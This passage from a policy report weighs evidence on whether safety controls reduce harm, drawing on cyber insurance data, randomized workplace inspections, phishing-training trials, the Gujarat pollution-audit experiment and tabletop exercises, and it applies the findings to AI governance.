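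Coalition's *5 Essential Insights From Our 2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) claims more broadly that more tools and spending have not made businesses safer, because businesses are twice as likely to have an incident as they were five years ago. This does not follow, since attackers also multiplied over those years and the rise might have been larger without the tools. Coalition presents its own "Active Insurance" as the solution to the paradox of more spending and more incidents.

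Even basic figures differ between insurers. At-Bay's average ransomware loss rose 16% to $508,000 in 2025, while Coalition's fell 19% to $262,000. The two insure different companies and may count costs differently, so one insurer's trend is weak evidence about the whole economy.

### Controls that a scanner can see

Insurers can scan a company's websites, mail servers and login pages from outside without permission. To find out what a scan can't detect, such as whether anyone reads the security alerts, they rely on questionnaires. Companies fill these in themselves, knowing that the answers may affect the price of their policy. Researchers therefore have to choose between scans, which give good data on only part of the network, and questionnaires, which cover all of it poorly.

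Most of the evidence concerns what is easy to measure, which Woods and Seymour call a searchlight effect. Research is therefore biased toward visible measures, as companies are. Attack surface and patching may rank first partly because scanners can detect them, and an internal control that nobody has studied could be just as good. The bias is less serious here because scanners detect roughly what attackers can see.

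Insurers lose money when they misjudge a client's risk, so they have strong reasons to find out which clients are safer. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) concludes that most still struggle to do so, partly because they see so little of their clients' internal security. A customer reading a company's website is even less likely to be able to tell a good program from a bad one.

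### A safety certificate that went with fewer injuries

Workplace injuries are common enough to count, so factories are a better place to test whether a certificate goes with fewer incidents. OHSAS 18001 was an international standard for managing health and safety at work, and the basis for ISO 45001. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it required processes such as identifying hazards and checking controls, but set no maximum number of accidents.

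Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US injury data for individual workplaces. They found that workplaces that sought certification already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones, a selection effect. They attribute a further 20% fall in cases after certification to the certificate itself.

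To separate the effect of certification from differences that existed beforehand, they matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and compared how each group changed over time. Suppose workplaces that will seek a certificate start with 8 cases a year and the others with 10. Afterward, the first group has 6.4 and the second still has 10. A customer who chooses a certified supplier gets one with 36% fewer cases, but a factory that gets certified can expect a reduction of only 20%, from 8 to 6.4. The certificate is therefore more useful for identifying safer workplaces than for making them safer, though it helps with both.

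The method removes fixed differences between the groups, but not the effects of other changes that coincide with certification. A new manager might apply for the certificate and replace the dangerous machines in the same year. Employers also keep the injury records, and they might become more reluctant to record a sprained wrist once certified.

An earlier study, *OHSAS 18001 Certification and Operating Performance* (Lo, Pagell and colleagues, 2014), examined whether safety certificates are just for show. If they were, the researchers reasoned, certification should raise sales by pleasing customers and change nothing else. If safety came at the expense of production, productivity and profits should fall. In 211 listed American manufacturers, safety, sales, productivity and profitability all improved, with larger gains where production was more complex and had less slack. These results are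 evidence against the certificates being purely ceremonial, although well-managed companies might improve on all four measures anyway.

These results count against the strongest sociological claims about auditing, since real reductions in harm can accompany a standard that inspects only the system. But a factory manager learns of an injury within hours and can change the procedure that caused it. Means-ends decoupling should be less of a problem there than at a company trying to prevent something that has never happened.

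### One checklist with two results

Operating teams using the World Health Organization's surgical checklist pause before anesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room to confirm such things as the patient's identity and the planned operation. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared patients treated before and after eight hospitals around the world introduced the checklist, about 7,700 in all. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate fell from 11% to 7%.

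Ontario then pushed all its hospitals to adopt a surgical safety checklist and required them to report publicly how often they used it. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared the outcomes of more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted the checklist. The death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

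The change in deaths was not statistically significant, but there may still have been an effect. The confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. That rules out a reduction close to the halving in the first study, but not a reduction of a fifth, which would have saved about 150 lives in three months.

Defenders of the checklist, including the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape, replied that the Ontario study had probably measured the effect of completing the form, not of using the checklist as intended. In the first eight hospitals, local leaders trained the teams, but staff under a mandate can tick every box without pausing to talk. Three months may also be too short to change how surgeons and nurses work together. Ontario's very high compliance rates were reported by the hospitals themselves.

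Later results give this reply some support. In South Carolina, 14 hospitals completed a program that helped them introduce the checklist properly. Their death rate after surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% between 2010 and 2013, while the rate at the state's other hospitals rose slightly. The 14 hospitals had volunteered, so selection could explain part of the difference. In a Norwegian trial that randomized the order in which surgical units at two hospitals began using the checklist, complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%.

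The defenders' reply can't be tested if the only evidence that hospitals used the checklist well is that their results improved. Someone has to watch operations and record whether teams really pause, independently of how the patients do. Even if the defenders are right about the checklist, Ontario's experience is discouraging about mandates, because a government can more easily make hospitals adopt a form than make surgical teams talk to each other.

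### Committees with a number to watch

Committees have been linked to better results in at least one field, workplace diversity. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 private American workplaces from 1971 to 2002 to see which diversity programs preceded an increase in the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Diversity training and evaluations of managers had the least effect, and mentoring and networking programs had modest effects. The broadest gains came after employers made someone responsible for diversity by setting up a committee, appointing dedicated staff or writing an affirmative action plan. The other programs also worked better at these workplaces.

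Lauren Edelman's research showed that judges gave employers credit for diversity committees and similar structures without asking whether they worked. Kalev and colleagues suggest that some of them did. These findings are compatible, because judges who do not check whether a structure works will credit effective and ineffective ones alike. Employers may have created committees when their leaders became serious about diversity, in which case the leaders' commitment would explain some of the improvement.

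Unlike most AI safety committees, these committees could see whether they were succeeding, because larger employers already had to count their managers by race and sex every year for the federal government.

### Disclosure rules that changed conduct

Since 2013 the United Kingdom has required listed companies to state their greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The Impact of Carbon Disclosure Mandates on Emissions and Financial Operating Performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared affected companies with similar ones elsewhere in Europe. The British companies' emissions fell by about 8% relative to the others. The emissions data came from the European emissions trading system, so the drop could not have come from changes in how companies wrote their annual reports.

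That system had already made emissions from individual plants public. The new rule mostly made the information easier to find, by putting one total in a document investors already read. A similar thing happened in American mining. In *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports*, Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017) found that citations fell by 11% and injuries by 13% after a 2010 law made companies include their mines' safety records in financial reports. The mine regulator had already been publishing the same records on its website for years.

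Both rules give people with power over the company a measure of the harm, or something very close to it. Most AI disclosure rules instead require a description of policies and tests. New York City's hiring law does require a number, but an employer can decide that the law does not apply to it. A British company could not avoid reporting by deciding that it had no emissions.

### Applying the findings to AI

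The cybersecurity results apply most directly to deployers, whose AI systems run on the same networks as their other systems. An attacker who gets in through an old VPN can steal the records a chatbot draws on without ever using the chatbot. AI agents also have an attack surface, which a company can shrink by removing their access to accounts, tools and data they don't need. This costs little and requires no new product. Nobody has yet checked this measure against incident records, so the case for it rests on reasoning from cybersecurity.

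The difference between having a control and using it fully should also apply to AI safety controls. A guardrail may block dangerous requests or only log them, and it may cover one chatbot or all of them, just as endpoint software may cover only a quarter of a company's computers.

Patching applies less well to AI models. A deployer can install a fix for ordinary software within days, but it cannot repair a vendor's model, and a new version of the model may add faults as well as fix them. Faster attacks may also make a seven-day patching target less useful. At-Bay already sees attackers exploiting flaws more quickly and expects them to use AI more.

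Many AI harms involve no break-in. Woods and Seymour note that none of the controls in their review would stop a criminal from imitating a chief executive's voice. Those controls also wouldn't stop a lender's model from wrongly rejecting applicants.

Better data may come from insurers. Some cyber policies now cover attacks that corrupt an AI system's training data, according to Pain and Romanosky, and in December 2026 Coalition argued that most AI risk belongs in cyber and technology liability policies. As claims accumulate, insurers could calculate ratios for AI controls as Marsh McLennan did for hardening. They would learn more by asking whether a guardrail blocks requests, and on which systems, than by asking whether the company has one.

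Claims will be less informative about failures that many customers share. If 1,000 companies use the same model and one fault affects them all on the same day, an insurer receives 1,000 claims but has observed only one failure. The SonicWall attacks were a small example of this. Pain and Romanosky report that uncertainty about such accumulated losses already makes insurers reluctant to cover cyber risks.

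There may never be a useful claims record for catastrophes at frontier developers, because no insurer could pay for the worst outcomes. The statistics on factories and networks come from harms that happened thousands of times to thousands of organizations, while frontier developers are trying to prevent any catastrophe at all.

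## Randomized experiments on training, inspection and auditing

Insurance data cannot separate the effect of a control from the effect of being the kind of company that adopts it. If a coin toss decided which companies got the control, the groups with and without it would include about the same share of well-run companies, and a large difference in incidents would point to the control itself. Random assignment also evens out unmeasured differences, which no statistical adjustment can do.

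Following companies over time is not enough to show that a safety program works. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) runs a voluntary program for workplaces with good safety practices. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a below-average injury rate is a condition of membership. In testimony to Congress titled *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine (2012) imagines 100 average companies that adopt the program's methods, and supposes that the methods have no effect. Two years later, some of the companies have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join, so every member will have improved since adopting the methods even though the methods did nothing.

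### Phishing training at a hospital

Phishing emails trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving up a password. Many companies send their staff simulated phishing emails and show a training page to anyone who clicks. These exercises are easy to document, and some companies run them partly to satisfy regulations or insurers' guidelines.

Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested phishing training on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health. The hospital system randomly divided the employees into five groups of about 3,950. Over eight months in 2023, it sent each employee one simulated phishing email a month, using ten different emails in all. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups got a page of tips or an interactive quiz, in either a generic version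 or one about the email they had just fallen for. The generic versions came straight from Proofpoint, a security vendor, and the other two were adapted from them.

Employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, which averaged 13.8% across the ten emails. After adjusting for the email, the month and each person's earlier failures, Ho and colleagues put the reduction in the odds of clicking at 9.5%, with a confidence interval from 5% to 14%. The effect is very unlikely to be chance, but the choice of email mattered far more:

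| Subject of the email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, four training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9% to 32.0% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9% to 27.4% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4% to 20.1% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.0% to 1.3% |
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5% to 2.4% |

A company without a control group could easily credit training for a drop in failures that came from sending an easier email. If it sent the vacation email in January and the password email in December, its failure rate would fall by about 95%, even if it had trained nobody.

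Summaries can mislead in the other direction too. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* states that more employees fell for the emails as time went on, from 10% in the first month to more than half by the eighth. But the later figure counts everyone who had clicked at least once by then, so it could not fall over time.

### A success story without a control group

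*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European company for a year. Anyone who clicked on a simulated phishing email had to take a short course. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, and Tóth and colleagues credit the training. But the study had no untrained comparison group, and the share of recipients who fell for each email ranged from 0% to 36%. Some emails went to only one of the 30 groups of employees and others to 24. Part of the improvement may be real, but the study cannot show how much.

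They also report that about 70% of the people who failed once never failed again, which they take as strong evidence for immediate feedback. Chance alone would produce a similar figure. Each person received at most ten emails, and the average failure rate was 5.1%. If everyone received ten emails, had a 5.1% chance of failing each time and learned nothing, 41% would fail at least once and 32% exactly once, so 78% of those who failed would never fail again.

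A company can easily fix this by leaving a random tenth of its staff out of the training for a year and sending them the same test emails as everyone else. If that seems too risky, it can at least keep the mix of easy and hard emails the same each month.

### Why the training did so little

By design, only people who click see the training. In a typical month of the hospital trial, about 10% of employees clicked, and 44% never clicked in all eight months. Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24% of them. Earlier laboratory studies found much larger benefits, but their volunteers had agreed to pay attention, in one case for 15 minutes.

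The most hopeful result is that employees who completed the interactive quiz were 19% less likely to fail a later phishing test than those who received it but didn't finish. This may be a selection effect, since people who finish a phishing quiz are probably more careful with email anyway. Ho and colleagues argue against that explanation because people who completed the page of tips showed no such improvement. But completing the tips took only a click, so it may be a weaker sign of carefulness. A trial that randomly required some employees to finish the quiz could settle this. Even if the quiz caused the whole 19% reduction and had the same effect on everyone, more than a quarter of staff would still click on the vacation email.

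The hospital also requires a yearly security course from another vendor, KnowBe4. Because every employee has to take it, Ho and colleagues could not randomize it and instead compared employees by how long ago they had finished. Earlier studies had found that people forget such lessons within months, so employees who had finished recently should have done better, but they did not. This comparison provides no evidence that the course works, though it is weaker evidence than the trial and would miss any benefit that lasts for years.

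Ho and colleagues also review earlier randomized trials of phishing training, whose results were no more encouraging. Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained employees after three rounds of emails. Lain and colleagues followed 14,000 employees of another organization for 15 months and found that those who received training failed phishing tests more often. In a later, smaller trial by the same group, training helped slightly, but no more than an email warning employees of consequences if they failed again.

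In *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026) found that employees who engaged with the training page were more likely to keep clicking on phishing emails than those who dismissed it. They suggest that training may embolden people if clicking has no consequences. However, their study relied on statistical adjustment, and they warn that standard analyses of phishing logs can be badly wrong about whether such programs work.

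The hospital trial covered one organization and counted clicks, not stolen passwords. It also did not test whether training makes people report suspicious emails sooner, which could protect colleagues who have not opened them yet. Still, the trial's results make it unlikely that mock phishing explains much of the lower incident rate associated with it in insurance data.

### Random inspections in California

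Workplace inspections are hard to evaluate because inspectors often visit after an accident. Inspected workplaces therefore look more dangerous than others. Injuries also usually fall after a bad year, even without an inspection, so an inspection that had no effect would often appear to have reduced them.

California's workplace safety agency avoided both problems between 1996 and 2006 by randomly picking some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency had not picked.

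The study counted injuries from workers' compensation claims rather than company logs, because inspectors often make companies keep more complete logs. In the late 1980s, the injury rates reported by very large factories more than doubled after OSHA fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor records. An evaluation based on those logs could have mistaken better recording for an increase in injuries caused by enforcement.

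Injuries fell by 9.4% relative to the comparison group (confidence interval 2% to 18%), and the cost of injuries fell by 26% (confidence interval 8% to 51%). Both estimates are imprecise.

The study found no sign that OSHA inspections destroy jobs, as critics claim they do. Employment at the inspected companies was 2.7% higher than it would otherwise have been, with a confidence interval from a 0.5% loss to a 5.8% gain, so a large loss of jobs is unlikely. The result for sales is less reassuring, because the interval includes a fall of up to 8.4%. By 2006, 4.4% of the inspected companies and 5.6% of the others had closed, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

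Levine estimates that an inspection saves employers and their insurers $98,000 to $197,000 over five years. Most of this is indirect costs, such as lost production, which he derives from a survey of executives. Savings on claims alone are about $33,000, almost ten times the $3,400 that a comparable federal inspection cost the government. This comparison leaves out what employers spent on making their workplaces safer.

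The researchers did not have the list from which the agency drew its random sample, so they found their own comparison companies. Inspectors also had some discretion to skip companies in the sample. For these reasons, the US Department of Labor, in its review, classifies the study as nonexperimental and rates its causal evidence as "moderate", though it accepts that the inspections probably caused at least part of the improvement.

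The same researchers later studied a federal program that assigned inspections by a true lottery among 13,251 of the country's more dangerous workplaces. *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*, published by Arnold Ventures, the foundation that supported the work, reports that in the main analysis an inspection reduced serious injuries by only 4% over about four years, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. Nearly a quarter of the workplaces that lost the lottery were inspected within the next three years anyway, which would have hidden some of the benefit.

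*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimates that inspections reduced serious injuries by 9% over five years, or 2.4 injuries per inspection. The lower figure deserves more weight than it usually gets, because the researchers chose that analysis in advance. They also calculate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by choosing workplaces better, and nearly that many by inspecting the workplaces where it expected the most injuries.

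### Auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 a court in the Indian state of Gujarat ordered heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, a factory could not keep the same auditor for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certification.

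*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that this system produced largely made-up numbers. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would have cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. Auditors reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particles in smoke, with 73% just below it. Independent engineers measured the same chimneys and found 59% over the limit.

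The researchers and the regulator randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover the real cost.
3. Engineers repeated a random 20% of the measurements without warning.
4. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the engineers' earned more.

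Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this to about 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came more from changing auditors' incentives than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the researchers' own network, J-PAL, reports this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants, which makes the result sound broader than it was. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The estimated fall in pollution also depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the control group. When Duflo and colleagues capped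 the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The dirtiest factories cleaned up the most, probably because the regulator punished large violations more severely. It threatened to close a factory or cut off its power in fewer than 10% of cases when pollution was less than one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases when pollution was over ten times the limit. An honest audit was therefore unlikely to lead to such a threat against a factory slightly over the limit.

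Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per factory and the benefits at $7,300. In 2015 the regulator began assigning auditors at random across the state.

The experiment tested the four parts together, so it cannot show which mattered. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests the bonus helped. The parts may also depend on one another. If auditors had received higher fees but nobody had checked their work, they could have kept the money and gone on inventing numbers. Burnat and Davidson's economic model supports audit rights, but a company that chooses its own auditor and gives it full access to its systems has adopted only part of what worked in Gujarat.

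### What may explain the difference

| | Phishing training | California inspections | Gujarat audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The employer | A government inspector | An auditor the factory neither chooses nor pays |
| Consequence of a bad result | A training page, with no effect on the person's job | Orders to fix hazards, and possible fines | Penalties, up to loss of the power supply |
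| What has to change | How carefully each person reads each email | The workplace | The factory's emissions |
| Main effect | 9.5% lower odds of clicking | 9.4% fewer injuries | 80% fewer false reports and less pollution |

Independent people carried out the inspections and audits, which had consequences, and employers could respond with lasting physical changes. One plausible hypothesis is that these features, all of which the phishing training lacked, make a visible measure reduce harm.

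But the last row of the table shows that, in relative terms, the training worked about as well as the California inspections. The inspections look much better because each injury is a separate harm, so 9% fewer injuries means roughly 9% less harm, while an attacker may need only one click. If an attacker emails 20 employees and each has a 13.8% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one will click is 95%. Lowering each person's chance to 12% reduces this only to 92%. Equally effective training might be well worth having against a harm that grows with every mistake, such as staff sending customers wrong answers from a chatbot.

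Other evidence on whether consequences matter is mixed. The warning email worked as well as training, which supports the idea that they do. However, Ho and colleagues cite research suggesting that making phishing training compulsory, or rewarding people for it, does not improve the results. The Gujarat team also tested more frequent government inspections, which were independent and carried consequences. According to the team's grant summary on Grantome, compliance improved only modestly and at high cost, because the regulator had to inspect and threaten many factories to get a few to clean up.

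Three settings are too few to separate three explanations, especially when they also differ in country, industry and kind of harm. A better test would vary one feature at a time. For example, a regulator could give every factory in a study an independent auditor and randomly choose some where the auditor's findings trigger automatic fines. One later experiment in Gujarat comes close to isolating the effect of consequences. Factories in the city of Surat already had devices that continuously measured the particles in their smoke. The regulator put a random half of the factories into a market where they had to pay for their emissions, and J-PAL reports that these factories cut emissions by 20% to 30% compared with the rest.

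### Running these experiments on AI companies

Deployers could copy the hospital trial most easily. A bank with 4,000 employees might give a random half of them a course on using AI safely, then insert errors into some AI-written drafts and count how many each group catches. Researchers can also run similar trials on AI agents, where finding subjects is much easier.

An experiment that assigns inspections by lottery needs many companies and a harm that somebody measures. New York City's AI hiring law might meet both conditions. If the department that enforces it chose by lottery which employers' hiring tools to examine, it could later compare the examined and unexamined employers on how many had published an audit and how equally their tools treated applicants. The department would have to measure equal treatment itself, because employers that publish nothing would otherwise be missing from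 the comparison. A lottery is also a fair way to choose when inspectors cannot visit everyone.

The Gujarat design would suit audits of hiring tools, and perhaps certification to ISO/IEC 42001. Companies would pay into a common fund, a regulator or standards body would assign the auditors, and a second team would repeat a fifth of the work. Researchers could learn within months whether the audits had become more accurate. Learning whether harm had fallen would be harder, because few AI harms are as easy to measure as factory pollution.

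There are too few frontier developers to compare them with one another using any of these designs, but randomization could be useful inside a single developer. Suppose a developer reports 200 safety test results, of which 20 are wrong, and an outside team repeats 40 chosen at random. The team has about a 99% chance of picking at least one wrong result. If the developer chose the 40 itself, it could leave out all 20 wrong results.

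## Evaluations of tabletop exercises

A tabletop exercise produces mostly conversation, so its results are harder to measure than those of the hospital's mock phishing emails, where clicks could be counted. Organizers usually judge an exercise by asking the participants whether it helped. Few researchers have checked how people perform when a real emergency follows.

### From the scenario to the list of fixes

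Suppose a retailer rehearses a leak of customer records. A dozen managers, engineers and lawyers sit around a table, and a facilitator reads the opening scenario, in which a customer has posted a screenshot of the retailer's chatbot giving a stranger's home address. The participants explain what they would do. At set times, the facilitator adds new information, which organizers call "injects". After 20 minutes, the chatbot's vendor replies that it can't reproduce the fault. After 40, a journalist calls. After an hour, the group learns that the only engineer who can switch off the chatbot is on a flight.

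Observers take notes, and the organizers write an after-action report. In the method used by FEMA, the US disaster agency, this report includes an improvement plan that lists corrective actions. A useful plan gives each action an owner and a deadline, such as "by March 1, the head of engineering will authorize two more people to switch off the chatbot".

An exercise like this could plausibly make roles clearer, reveal gaps and speed up the response. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) lists nine topics that a company's AI incident policy should address, including who makes decisions, how to reproduce the fault and who revises the procedures over time. If participants argue about any of these for ten minutes, they have found a gap with little effort.

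But talking about a leak makes the chatbot less likely to leak only if somebody acts on what the group noticed, for example by removing the chatbot's access to home addresses it never needed. People at a table can also assume that everything works. *Educating, training, and exercising for infectious disease control* reports that the organizers of an Irish exercise run in real time found their communication protocols hard to put into practice.

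### Confidence before and after

Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, found 15 studies on how to run such exercises well. Most were about tabletops, and ten each described a single exercise. The evidence came mainly from participant surveys, debriefs and the exercise designers' reflections. Only six studies gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria.

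The review concerned the design of exercises, so it excluded studies that reported only their results. Chambers and colleagues also summarize the wider literature, in which exercises improved participants' knowledge and confidence and helped organizations find gaps in their plans. They call the effect on real emergencies "an underdeveloped area of research". The evidence for it comes mainly from a few studies of healthcare settings and first responders.

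In *Disaster Preparedness Training for Emergency Medicine Residents Using a Tabletop Exercise*, 18 trainee doctors took part in an exercise. Their average score on a test of medical knowledge went from 63% to 64%, while their self-rated confidence rose from 2 to 4 out of 5. Only 13 people answered the second survey, and all of them called the exercise an effective way to teach. The participants may have learned things the test did not cover, such as whom to call. If they did not, the exercise made them feel much readier than they were, which is the harm Schneier warns of in security theater.

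Participants' feedback is more useful when they name something to fix. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* reports on tabletop exercises in four countries. In Cook Islands and Mongolia, more than 85% of participants felt better prepared afterward, but that result gives a health ministry little guidance on what to do next. Participants in Lebanon called for more tangible pandemic plans, which a ministry can write.

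### Hurricane Pam

In July 2004, more than 300 people from federal, state and local agencies spent a week planning for "Hurricane Pam", a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed 67,000 people. Hurricane Katrina struck the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's investigation into Katrina, traces what officials did between the exercise and the hurricane.

Planners normally write a plan and then test it. They had only six weeks, so they used the exercise to write the plan instead, and had a 120-page draft two weeks after the last workshop. Officials made far more progress on some of the problems than on others:

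| Problem | Progress before Katrina | What happened in Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Medical screening of rescued people | Planners had designed triage stations | Rescuers took some survivors to two of the three planned stations |
| Transport for rescued people | Planners wanted 600 buses and 1,200 drivers ready 50 hours before landfall, but no level of government arranged them | Rescuers left many people on dry ground for days without food or water |
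| Patients trapped in hospitals | Planners had no solution | An official email on the day of landfall noted that nobody had finished planning for this |

A month before Katrina, participants in a follow-up workshop judged that they were "less than 10% done" with planning transport. New Orleans had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. An earlier follow-up, due in September 2004, was delayed because FEMA could not find $15,000 for travel expenses, 1% of the $1.5 million it had committed to the project by the time of the storm.

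Eric Tolbert, FEMA's former director of response, thought the response to Katrina would have gone even worse without the exercise. The head of the contractor that ran it told the Senate that it had helped save lives. She had an interest in saying so, but the use of the triage stations supports her claim. The full Senate report, *Hurricane Katrina*, found that officials had used parts of the draft plans with some success but had ignored or poorly applied many of the exercise's warnings.

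The exercise therefore helped mostly where officials followed it up. Triage stations may have been easier to arrange than 600 buses, so effort may not explain the whole difference. Counting Hurricane Pam as one completed exercise would not show whether the buses would arrive.

### Two pandemic rehearsals

In October 2016, the British government rehearsed an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus. The exercise showed that the country's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic and that social care was a weak point. COVID-19 arrived more than three years later. By then, officials had drafted emergency legislation, which helped the government write the Coronavirus Act quickly in 2020, but much of the other work was unfinished, partly because staff had moved to preparing for a no-deal exit from the European Union.

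In its *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the public inquiry into the pandemic recommended holding regular UK-wide pandemic exercises and publishing their findings. A June 2025 progress update (UK Government, 2025) marked a related recommendation, for published reports on preparedness, as closed, but not these two. Publication matters because outsiders cannot check whether a government has fixed a problem they don't know about.

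The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran its own influenza series, Crimson Contagion, in 2019. According to a City of Chicago presentation (2019), the series began with an internal tabletop exercise in January and ended with a four-day functional exercise, a more realistic rehearsal, in August. In the scenario, tourists spread a new influenza from China, and planners expected 110 million Americans to fall ill. A draft report described widespread confusion at the federal level, according to Government Technology. The final version, HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), opens its findings with legal authority, funding and planning.

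HuffPost, citing The New York Times, reported that the Trump administration did little to act on many of the lessons. But the administration had little time. HHS finished the report in January 2020, the month the United States confirmed its first COVID-19 case and only five months after the main exercise. New laws and budgets usually take longer than that, though lack of time does not excuse Britain's inaction.

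All three exercises became famous because a disaster followed and exposed the unfinished work. Investigators seldom write about an exercise when officials fixed the problems it found and the later emergency went smoothly, so these cases can't show how often exercises help. They do show that officials can identify a problem correctly, in detail and early enough to act, and still not solve it.

### Twelve findings at two companies

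Suppose two retailers hold the chatbot exercise and find the same 12 gaps. Both would need 26 hours to stop a real leak, and each gap accounts for two of those hours. The chatbot would expose 1,000 customer records an hour. A year later, one retailer has closed 2 gaps and the other 10.

| | Before the exercise | 2 of 12 closed | 10 of 12 closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly probability of a leak | 2% | 2% | 2% |
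| Hours to stop a leak | 26 | 22 | 6 |
| Records exposed per leak | 26,000 | 22,000 | 6,000 |
| Expected records exposed per year | 520 | 440 | 120 |

The first retailer has cut its expected harm by 15% and the second by 77%. Yet both can truthfully tell a regulator that they rehearsed an AI incident with senior staff, and their participants may have finished equally confident. The number of closed findings is therefore a much better measure than the number of exercises.

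The share of findings closed is still an imperfect measure, because findings differ in importance. Suppose the missing engineer accounts for 13 of the 26 hours and the other 11 gaps account for one hour each. If the first retailer closes the largest gap and one small one, it can stop a leak in 12 hours, while the second needs 16 if it closes ten small ones. A regulator who rewarded the share of findings closed would also encourage companies to record only easy ones. A company can also mark a finding as closed without fixing it, for example by adding a second engineer's name to a document without giving that engineer the password.

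A repeat test avoids most of these problems. An inspector could ask each retailer, without warning, to switch off a test copy of its chatbot, and time how long it takes. Researchers could also run an experiment in which every company holds the exercise, but a randomly chosen half must also prove after 90 days that they have fixed the problems they found. All the companies would then face the same surprise test.

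### Tested plans and cheaper breaches

The best-known figures in favor of rehearsal come from IBM's annual study of data breaches (2023), which put the average cost of a breach at $4.45 million. Insurance Journal's *Average Cost of a Data Breach Has Reached an All-Time High* (2023) reports that breaches cost $1.49 million less at organizations with high levels of response planning and testing than at those with low levels. TechRepublic's *IBM Report* adds that organizations strong in incident response resolved their incidents 54 days faster. But ASIS International's *How Proactive Incident Response Planning Reduces Breach Costs* (2023), drawing on the same study, reports a saving of about $232,000. This smaller figure probably compares organizations with a tested plan to the average, rather than to those with low levels of planning and testing.

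Neither figure shows what the planning caused. IBM studies only organizations that have had a breach, so its data also can't show whether planning makes one less likely. The data shows signs of the same confounding that affects insurers' data. IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025* (2025) estimates how 30 factors relate to the cost of a breach. Response planning is no longer among them, but "quantum security tools" are, and the report associates them with breaches that cost about $197,000 less. Attackers in 2025 did not have quantum computers that could break encryption, so tools against such computers can hardly have made those breaches cheaper. It is more likely that well-run organizations tend to have these tools, and the same may be true of rehearsals.

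The 54-day saving also looks too large to come from exercises alone. In the 2025 report, the average breach took 181 days to find and another 60 to contain. A tabletop exercise usually begins after the breach has been noticed, so it can mainly shorten containment. A saving almost as long as the whole containment period probably includes the effect of better monitoring.

The law firm Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026) recommends regular exercises, citing newer IBM data in which breaches that lasted more than 200 days cost $5.65 million on average, compared with $4.32 million for shorter ones. However, serious breaches may take longer to resolve, and the firm also runs tabletop exercises for clients.

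### AI exercises in 2025 and 2026

Organizers of AI exercises have published a good deal about what participants found but very little about any fixes that followed. The most detailed recent account is *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). In Germany, the Netherlands and France, groups of 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members facing a wave of cyberattacks. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model the government had funded, so acting against its developer meant admitting a mistake. In the second round, a competitor released an equally capable model that anyone could download and that had few safeguards, so pressure on FlowGPT's developer no longer helped.

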